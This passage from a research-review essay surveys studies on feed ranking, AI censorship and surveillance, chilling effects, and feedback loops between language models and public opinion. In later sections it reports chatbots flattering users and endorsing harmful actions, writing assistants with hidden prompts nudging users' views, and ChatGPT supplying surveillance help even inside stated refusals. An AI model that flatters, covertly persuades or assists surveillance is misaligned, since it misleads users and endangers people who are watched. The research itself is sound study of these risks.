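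A later experiment on X suggests another explanation. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, randomly assigned. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off. In the table, positive numbers on political measures mean a shift towards conservative positions.

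| | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Views on policy and current news (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable (percentage points) | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky (percentage points) | 7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account (percentage points) | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The first figure in the right-hand column is 0.02. It would be about −0.12 if switching off the ranking had undone its effect. None of the figures in that column is distinguishable from zero, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because about three times as many people took part in that comparison as in the other. The published results imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for overall views, which rules out a full reversal within seven weeks.

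The researchers attribute this to ranking's effect on whom people followed. The ranked feed showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, and some users began following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. A chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people the experiment had moved to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched. In the Meta experiment, users similarly kept following the accounts they had followed under the old ranking.

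However, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the ranking on and switching it off in different groups of people. The first group had previously chosen the chronological feed and the second had stayed on the default, so the two may react differently. Adjusting for age, education and other measured differences didn't change the result, but it can't rule out differences in personality. The effect was also modest. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves the middle person past about 5% of the others, and party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change.

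The effect didn't depend on keeping the ranking in place, which is the important result for entrenchment. A company could slant a feed for a few weeks and then make it neutral. Users would still be following the accounts the slanted feed had recommended, but a later auditor would find nothing wrong with the algorithm. This is a weak form of entrenchment because users can unfollow those accounts, but they would first have to notice that they should.

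### Protection or control in democracies

Defenders of moderation in democracies argue that an unmoderated platform isn't free either. Threats drive people out of a discussion, and thousands of fake accounts can bury everyone else's posts, which is censorship by flooding in Roberts's sense. The town forum might need to delete many posts so that residents can discuss the car ban. Critics reply that whoever writes the policy decides what counts as a threat or a fake account, and that the software will enforce a bad definition as efficiently as a good one.

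Errors in automated moderation partly support the critics' case. Ryan and colleagues note that biased moderation systems in democracies have suppressed marginalised groups, usually because of weak oversight or commercial pressure. They consider intent the crucial difference from China, where the suppression is deliberate. But someone whose post has disappeared can't tell whether it was suppressed deliberately, and a future government could use the same software for deliberate suppression.

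Random errors probably have little effect on public opinion as a whole. If they hid 3% of the critics in the town, all 100 opponents of the ban would still end up speaking. Errors that hide the people who speak first are much more dangerous. If only half of the first 20 critics were hidden, the ten still visible would be too few to prompt anyone else to speak.

If a platform removes more posts from one party's supporters, those supporters may have broken the rules more often, or the rules may be slanted against them. To test this fairly, researchers would submit posts that differ only in their politics, as King and colleagues did in China. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear, liberal posts about 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely.

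This imbalance affects what users see whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove that anyone at X intended it. The algorithm also favoured posts with far more likes and comments, and conservative posts may have attracted more of them. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform.

Another experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the opposing party or to democracy up or down the feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. Someone could use the same method to protect debate by calming a feed before an election, or to control it by hiding angry criticism of the government.

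People who disagree about what platforms should remove might agree more easily on how to correct mistakes. Chinese users generally don't learn how a platform reached its decision and have no formal way to appeal. American users can usually publish a removed post on another site, although few of their readers may follow them there. X users could also choose a chronological feed in 2023, but the views of those accustomed to the ranked feed changed little after seven weeks without it.

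## AI surveillance, protest and self-censorship

Software that flags a post also records who wrote it, so censorship produces much of the information that surveillance needs. In September 2025 a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked about the conversation in a private message to a colleague. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague, and he had no way of knowing whether his name had been added to a list.

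### What AI adds to monitoring

Long before AI, governments could record far more than they could use. A police force with 10,000 street cameras and 50 people to watch them learns little from most of the footage, unless it goes back to look for a particular suspect. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for photographs already on file, so the police can identify a whole crowd. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population.

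Once software has a person's name, it can link records about them. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links ID cards to people's physical characteristics and continually checks for behaviour that the authorities consider a sign of instability (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*).

Officers used to search for keywords or read a sample, but a language model can read every message, and every phone call once other software has transcribed it. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts says this could also make governments less dependent on human agents, who have their own motives. An informer may protect a friend or invent a plot to please his boss. Jennifer Pan replies that the same models are producing huge amounts of new text, so nobody knows whether sorting through it all will become easier.

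*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that AI dramatically cuts the cost and labour of surveillance. But total spending may not fall, because cheaper monitoring can lead to more monitoring. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's total spending on domestic security. A Taiwanese institute put that spending at 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget.

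Surveillance can reduce dissent by catching people who act or by deterring people who haven't acted yet. These effects can occur separately, since a dummy camera deters people but can't catch them, and a hidden camera can catch people who don't know it is there. Deterrence raises the number of people someone needs to see speaking out before she joins in, while catching removes some of the people who would have spoken first. Both can leave the public quiet, but people who were deterred have not been detained and may speak up if their fear fades.

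### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether police purchases of AI reduce unrest, and whether those purchases lead to more AI. They collected 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese government bodies issued between 2013 and 2019 and matched them with a list of 7,837 face-recognition firms. This gave them 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

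Security agencies bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually made up of a city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the study's summary figures, that means about 18 more events were followed by about 0.7 more contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

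However, a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. The researchers therefore used the weather to identify unrest that depended partly on chance. When people are already protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether a local protest goes ahead, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy face recognition. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. The unrest predicted from these was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, about 0.38 standard deviations. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases, which suggests that bad weather was not affecting them through the local economy.

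The effect of police face recognition on unrest is harder to measure, because police buy it where they have had unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures that had already bought different amounts. If such weather led to four extra events in a prefecture with an average amount of police face recognition, it would lead to about three in a prefecture with one standard deviation more.

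| Technology already bought (one standard deviation more) | Reduction in the effect of weather on unrest | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies' face recognition | 25% | 0% to 49% |
| Security agencies' face recognition combined with cameras | 62% | 13% to over 100% |
| Other public bodies' face recognition | 5% | −2% to 11% |

High-resolution cameras without the software had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that footage is of little use if nobody can go through it. AI in hospitals and schools mostly didn't appear to prevent unrest either (last row of the table), which counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply bought more technology and had fewer protests. But the intervals for police and non-police AI overlap, so part of the difference could be chance. Adjusting for local income, population and government revenue raises the estimate for police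 AI to 28%, with an interval that only just excludes zero. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is much stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest.

The measure of unrest also depends on what news organisations report, so if the agencies that buy AI also get better at suppressing news, measured unrest could fall even if actual unrest does not. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. The first point fits poorly with King and colleagues' finding that censors concentrated on events with collective-action potential, although that research covered social media posts, not news reports.

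The contracts also helped the firms. Some firms won their first contract from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts can give a company money and large amounts of data, and it can use both to develop other products.

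Together these results suggest a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases help firms improve their AI, and better AI suppresses later unrest. Such a loop could continue after the officials who started it retire. But Beraja and colleagues measured each link separately and did not show that the additional software made the police more effective. They also don't claim that China's stability mainly depends on AI.

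The study doesn't measure private belief. Someone who stays home because of a camera may dislike the government as much as before, or more. It also can't separate detention from deterrence, since unrest would fall whether the police had detained the organisers or the organisers had become too afraid to act.

### Reading and speaking while watched

A better test of deterrence would change what people know about surveillance without changing the surveillance itself. Something close to this happened in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency was not monitoring people more intensely than before, but far more people knew about the monitoring.

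Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden disclosures and found an immediate drop. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports a drop of nearly 30% for articles about terrorist groups and their methods, while Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) reports 20%. Traffic fell more for topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive. It did not fall in the same way for less sensitive topics, so a general decline in Wikipedia use doesn't explain the result. A decline in news about terrorism might explain some of it.

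*Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) points out that Penney's data covered only about two years and only the English Wikipedia. It also cites later research that found no consistent chilling effect across languages.

Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) used Google data from eleven countries on 282 search terms that raters had scored for sensitivity. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. Searches that might interest the government had decreased slightly in the United States and not detectably elsewhere. The difference is a little surprising because the NSA mainly targeted communications abroad, but Americans had more reason to fear the American police.

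Surveillance may affect what people say more than what they read. In a 2016 survey experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some Americans of government monitoring and asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US airstrikes. The reminder mostly made people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them, and the effect depended on whether they considered the surveillance justified. If that is typical, monitoring would strengthen the spiral of silence by discouraging people who already feel outnumbered.

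The effects look larger where people go to prison for what they post. After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, the government arrested thousands of people, many for what they had written on social media. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) describes research that found a surge in Turkish users deleting old tweets and a significant fall in certain politically sensitive tweets. Fear is the obvious explanation for the deletions, but some of the fall in new tweets may have occurred because people who would have written them had been arrested.

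There is less evidence on monitoring by AI. *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* (Tech Policy Press) reports that when participants in a study realised that someone was monitoring their social media use, some posted less, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language. They had nothing to fear from the researchers, so people who expect a visit from the police might change their behaviour much more.

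Chatbot users also seem to hold back on politics. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey of 422 people, mostly in Europe, who often told chatbots about their work or education but rarely about their political views or religion. People who ran a language model on their own computer shared more in most categories, perhaps because no company could read what they wrote. But people who install a model may be keener users who would share more anyway, and many people never discuss politics with a chatbot because they have no wish to.

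Users have some reason to hold back in chats with AI. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that chats selected for human review can stay on file up to three years after the user deletes them. Google warns Gemini users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

Fear can change what people privately believe when it leads them to censor what they read. A resident who keeps quiet about a car ban still knows what she thinks of it, but if she is also afraid to ask a chatbot how many shops have closed, she may never learn that the ban is failing.

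### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran has used AI street cameras to detect women who don't cover their hair. China uses monitoring systems at home and also exports them. Law cites the research group InterSecLab's analysis of leaked documents, which found that exported systems score behaviour on a country's internet and flag some users as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

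Authoritarian surveillance can also reach people in democracies. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. According to Hussain, the operators designed the tool to find human rights protests, including those overseas, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. OpenAI could see these requests only because the operators used its service instead of downloading an open model.

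Democratic governments monitor political speech too. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The programme, called Catch and Revoke, followed pro-Palestinian protests on American campuses. A citizen punished for lawful speech can go to court and will probably win, but a foreign student who might have to leave the country within weeks has a strong reason to delete her posts and stay away from protests.

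Local police use cameras from Flock, an American company, that read licence plates and let officers search for a vehicle's movements. *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All* (Cotton, 2026) mentions a Florida officer accused of using them to track his estranged wife's car hundreds of times. In August 2026, Americans were spray-painting the cameras, cutting them down and shooting at them. The vandals knew about the misuse because journalists were free to report it. This fits Nandong's theoretical argument in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also stimulate dissent when citizens have access to public information.

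Consumer chatbots will help people build surveillance systems. Between March and May 2026, Hussain used ChatGPT's public website to submit 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, including camera networks, profiling individuals and code for face recognition. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. Some of its stated refusals still included instructions or working code.

The 60% success rate applies only to these requests, which Hussain chose to explore what ChatGPT would produce. Some of them could have come from an engineer working on an ordinary security system. Hussain also did not test the advice by building any of the systems. A large state has its own engineers and hardly needs ChatGPT for this, so the help would matter more to a small police force, an employer or a stalker.

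### The dictator's dilemma

Monitoring makes people careful about what they say, which makes it harder to learn what they think. A ruler who punishes criticism hears less of it, and may not notice growing anger until crowds are in the street. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. It is why some authoritarian governments run petition systems and secret opinion polls. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that such governments want to know what the public thinks without the public finding out.

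The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether AI removes this dilemma. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. The likely reason is that a model learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples. If nobody dares to write that the leader should resign, the training data contain few such posts, and the model has had little training to recognise them when thousands of people suddenly write them.

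Adding more Weibo posts barely improved the model, because they came from the same cautious people. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users could speak more freely, improved it significantly. Law doubts that foreign posts can fully make up for the missing ones, since people inside China use codes that people abroad don't. He advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't use their posts to learn new codes.

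Yang's result may be weaker for today's language models, which have already learned from large amounts of uncensored text. It also concerns the censorship of posts, whereas facial recognition works regardless of what a person thinks. But the result is relevant to fears of a permanent world dictatorship. Caplan thought such a regime would be more secure without freer countries, but it would also lose the free speech from which its software could learn to recognise dissent.

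Anastasopoulos and Lian extend the argument to predicting who will become a threat. Real threats are so rare that, as with banned posts, most alarms would be false. In their example, a 99% accurate system that scans a million people for ten real threats also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most alerts or investigate thousands of people who may come to resent the government for it.

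Their conclusion that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" however good AI becomes is too strong. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce only about ten false alarms. Reaching that rate would be very difficult, since people change their behaviour to avoid detection, but it is not mathematically impossible. A government could also have cheap software flag 10,000 people and a better model read all their messages, or it might accept a lot of mistakes, as a censor does.

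Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that officials distort the data and misuse the tools. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave each resident a coloured health code, and a red code could confine its owner to home. When customers of failing banks in Henan province planned to protest in 2022, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them travelling. This worked as surveillance but damaged trust in the codes, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think such failures can break what they call the "panopticon bluff". The panopticon was a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Similarly, a government that seems to see everything deters more people than it could catch, but this stops working once people notice how much it misses.

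Later that year, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns, and some criticised the leadership directly. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite heavy surveillance and censorship. The government eased the restrictions on 7 December, but the police also found and detained some of the protesters after the demonstrations.

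A government that is willing to kill protesters can survive even when surveillance fails to deter them. In Iran, cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting at them, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

### What private behaviour reveals

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance largely solves a government's problem of not knowing who opposes it. People can lie to an official or a pollster, but most can't keep up the pretence in all their messages, meetings with friends and online searches. A government that can monitor these can identify its most determined opponents and arrest them, instead of paying for schools and welfare to keep everybody content.

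Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, ID tracking and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in those that didn't yet. After a county completed the system, its government arrested more political activists and spent more on public security and less on welfare and other public goods. The order was not random, and the police may have started with counties where they expected trouble, but the results held up after Xu adjusted for earlier differences between counties. Most of the system predates modern AI, so the study is only indirect evidence of what AI would do.

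Xu and Yang can both be right, because they consider different information a government might want. To stop the protest in the town, the council only has to find the 20 residents who would speak first. It matters little if the other 80 hide their views. But if the council silences those 20 and then spends less on the town, the remaining residents will stay quiet, even though they may be angrier and like its policies less.

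The method Xu describes works less well against a movement with few organisers to arrest, such as the blank-paper protests. People also learn which private behaviour gives them away. They can leave their phones at home. They can also keep politics out of their chatbot conversations, as most people in the *PrivacySIM* survey already seem to do.

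## Feedback between AI systems and the opinions they learn from

People who keep politics out of their chatbot conversations also keep it out of the records that developers may use to train later models. Those models still learn opinions from published text, much of which language models now help to write. People take views and wording from models, and later models learn from what those people write, so public opinion could become fixed without anybody intending it.

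### How a small tilt could grow

Suppose the town's residents are evenly split on the car ban, but by chance 52 of the last 100 posts on the forum support it. A model learns from those posts. When a resident wants help with a post, the model writes three drafts in the proportions it has learned and offers the view that most of them take. If p is the share of supportive posts it learned from, the share it offers is

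3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.52 this gives 0.53, so the model exaggerates the lead only slightly. A new model then learns from the next batch of posts, and the process repeats. The table shows the percentage of posts that support the ban, ignoring any further chance variation.

| Who writes the posts | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes all of them | 52 | 65 | almost 100 | 100 |
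| The model writes 40%, and residents repeat the mix they last read | 52 | 55 | 62 | 94 |
| The model writes 40%, and residents write from their own experience | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If 52 of the first 100 posts had opposed the ban, opposition would have taken over instead, regardless of the ban's merits.

Whether a small lead grows depends on the residents as well as the model. When residents write from experience, each round multiplies the lead by 1.5 times the model's share of the posts, so the lead grows only if the model writes more than two-thirds of them. If residents instead repeat what they read, any exaggeration by the model makes the lead grow.

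### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a formal version of this worry. (They are a different team from the one that audited DeepSeek.) In their model, one AI adviser and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how many customers the town's shops have lost. In each round:

1. Each person makes a new observation, which is right on average but imprecise.
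2. Each person tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it.
3. The AI pools these reports and sends everyone the result.
4. Each person combines the AI's answer with their own observations.

In the last step, people mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with too much confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone else.

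Whether this does lasting damage depends on one condition:

n × a × b > 1

Here n is the number of people, a is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and b is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the product n × a × b is above 1, the group is certain never to settle on the true value; otherwise, it is certain to do so eventually. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when a and b are both slightly above 0.1, so the group can fail even if everyone ignores almost 90% of the confidence the AI expresses.

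The product is how much confidence one unit becomes after it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the product is above 1, the confidence they borrow from each other multiplies with every round, while real evidence only adds up. The earliest observations therefore end up with nearly all the weight, and later ones can't correct them.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the group's error, which is often small. Because the AI pools everyone's reports, independent errors mostly cancel. The model's equations imply that if 100 people's observations are typically off by 20 customers, their shared estimate will typically be off by at most 2. The group would be far too sure of an estimate that was nearly right. A serious error would require something more, such as an early rumour that misled everyone at once. Later evidence would normally correct the rumour, but in this model it would come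 too late.

The weights also stay fixed in the basic model, whereas real people might trust the AI less after it misled them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data both counteract lock-in. They leave open whether these effects are stronger than the feedback that drives it.

### Simulated opinions

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy acted as a trusted expert that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. On all four questions, the opinions clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1 by the end of the simulation. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, they started balanced around 0.5 and finished around 0.9.

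Averaging alone would have left those opinions near the middle, so the language model's own leanings probably explain much of the result. Two later papers give more reason to doubt such simulations. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), simulated people who had no contact with one another lost 44% of the variation in their opinions over ten rounds, and nearly all of that loss occurred by the second round. Those in groups lost 70% to 86%. At least half of the convergence in groups could therefore have happened without feedback between members.

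*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models started out more neutral than the people, and their opinions shifted more often but by smaller amounts. They also could not predict which comments people would find convincing. The simulations by Qiu and colleagues show that language models can bring one another into agreement, but this is weak evidence about human populations.

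### A year of real conversations

The best-known evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree that branches from broad groups into specific concepts. They called a set of messages diverse if two concepts picked at random from it were usually on distant branches. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

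They first checked whether the diversity of users' messages fell over the year, and found that it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a newer model version. Gradual influences, such as a changing mix of users, should not cause a sudden change on that date. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, four of the five alternative measures showed no reliable change. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically reliable.

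Even if the drops are real, they don't establish that a feedback loop exists. An update changes a model's style, abilities and refusals along with its training data, and any of these could change what people type. To establish the loop, Qiu and colleagues would have to show that the newer human data caused the narrowing. They also had to assume that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general, since OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations.

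Another problem is that the measure tracks subjects, not positions. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion both add "abortion" to the tree, so messages can become less diverse while opinions stay just as divided. The researchers call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The WildChat analysis still seems to lack a direct replication, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) treats the long-term behaviour of people and models together as an open question.

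In a laboratory experiment, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) tested how bias passes from people to an algorithm and back to people, using a much simpler task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. An algorithm trained on their slightly biased answers exaggerated the bias. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers changed their own in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them, and became more biased. But hardly anyone has a stake in how sad a set of faces looks, so people probably change their answers more readily on this task than they would on politics.

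### Writing assistants and their users' views

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how models pass opinions to people, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, which had a hidden prompt to favour one side and suggested the next words whenever they paused. Their posts were about twice as likely to argue that side as posts written without an assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant.

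Laziness explains only part of this, since people accepted a whole suggested sentence only about 12% of the time. Most didn't notice the slant. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. The slant was unusually strong, though, because the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence to counter GPT-3's tendency to go along with writers who argued firmly for the other side. Without any such instructions, the assistant's suggestions would probably have been less slanted.

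A follow-up study with more than 2,500 participants covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Those who used none of the suggestions also moved, so reading them was apparently enough to shift people's views.

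Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people before or after writing that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, however, a short warning roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's argument is separate from the user's own words and the user can answer it, whereas a suggested ending becomes part of a sentence the writer has already begun.

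AI writing assistants also change how people's opinions look to others, even when nobody has told the assistants to favour a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write a paragraph on a political question and then edit an AI's version of it until it reflected their view. Participants edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). The AI versions also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures.

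If most residents used such an assistant, they would look more certain and more alike on the town forum than they are. Someone with doubts about the car ban could then overestimate how firmly her neighbours support it, which is how a spiral of silence begins.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on AI wrote neutral essays nearly 70% more often. That group had only 27 people, who had chosen to rely on AI and so may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The two results are also compatible, because Röttger and colleagues gave the AI the writer's opinion, which it could then strengthen, while a model given only a question may give a cautious answer.

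*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays by writers invited to 195 *New York Times* debates with the responses of five leading models given only the debate questions. About 65% of the humans' main arguments appeared only once within a debate, compared with 3% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without overdoing it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because editors presumably invite writers who will disagree with one another. Five ordinary readers might also have repeated one another's arguments, though probably less than the models did.

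### Chatbots that agree with their users

Models also tend to tell people they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how agreement can mislead even a reasonable person. Suppose a resident suspects that the car ban is closing shops and asks a chatbot for examples. If the chatbot picks examples to fit her suspicion, she hears about three shops that closed and none of the four that opened. Every example is true, but she would have heard the same ones whether or not the ban was good for shops overall. If she takes them for a fair sample, she becomes more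 confident without learning anything about the ban's overall effect. In the same way, a neighbour who suspects that the ban is helping shops becomes more confident that it is.

An experiment tested this with a puzzle in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot gave random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% of people found it. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to agree. But politics has no equivalent of those random sequences, because nobody has a neutral supply of facts about rents or immigration.

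Experiments on political opinions found similar effects on certainty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3,285 people and four political topics, found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated the agreeable answers as better. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), making a chatbot more agreeable raised people's certainty by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. Labeling answers as AI-generated seems to help as little here as it did with writing assistants. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, telling participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues that an answer came from an AI made no difference.

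AI systems that agree with their users work against the convergence that Qiu and colleagues describe. But this agreement could still make a majority opinion harder to change, since most of the people it makes more certain already hold that opinion.

### AI-written text and the next models

This feedback loop requires text written with AI to reach later models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models. After correcting for AI detectors' errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

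This is well below the two-thirds in the invented example, but the two figures measure different things. The measured share includes pages where AI only polished a person's own opinion, and pages with no political content, such as a roofing firm's. AI text is most common on the sites that few others link to (27.5%) and least common on the most central ones (11.6%), so a developer who favours well-known sites would take in less of it. A developer who wants English text would take in more, since the share is 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

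Forums, where people argue about politics, may have less AI-written text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate, now old, that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

It is easier to show that AI-written text makes later models' output less varied than to show that it changes the opinions they express. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research finding that models already produce less varied text than people do, and that training on AI-written text makes this worse. But the cause these studies identify most consistently is post-training. If they are right, much of the problem comes from a stage that developers control directly, and removing AI-written text from the web would not fix it.

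Narrowing may also stop well before everyone sounds the same. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who kept adjusting their style to a shared model. Diversity fell at first and then levelled off, and the fall was faster and larger when the model also learned from the authors. Tailoring the model to each author left about three times as much diversity as a purely shared one. For opinions, though, tailoring could make things worse, because a chatbot tailored to each user's views might agree with the user more.

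### What could slow or reverse the loop

A chatbot may show people arguments they would not otherwise meet. When Kim and colleagues asked for a varied set of essays, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments that human writers had made, and five models together produced 74%. The models also produced many arguments that none of the writers had used. Someone who reads one newspaper might therefore hear more sides from a chatbot, provided she asks for them. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites evidence that models' answers are less varied than the results of simple web searches, but a more useful comparison would be with the few sources a person normally relies on.

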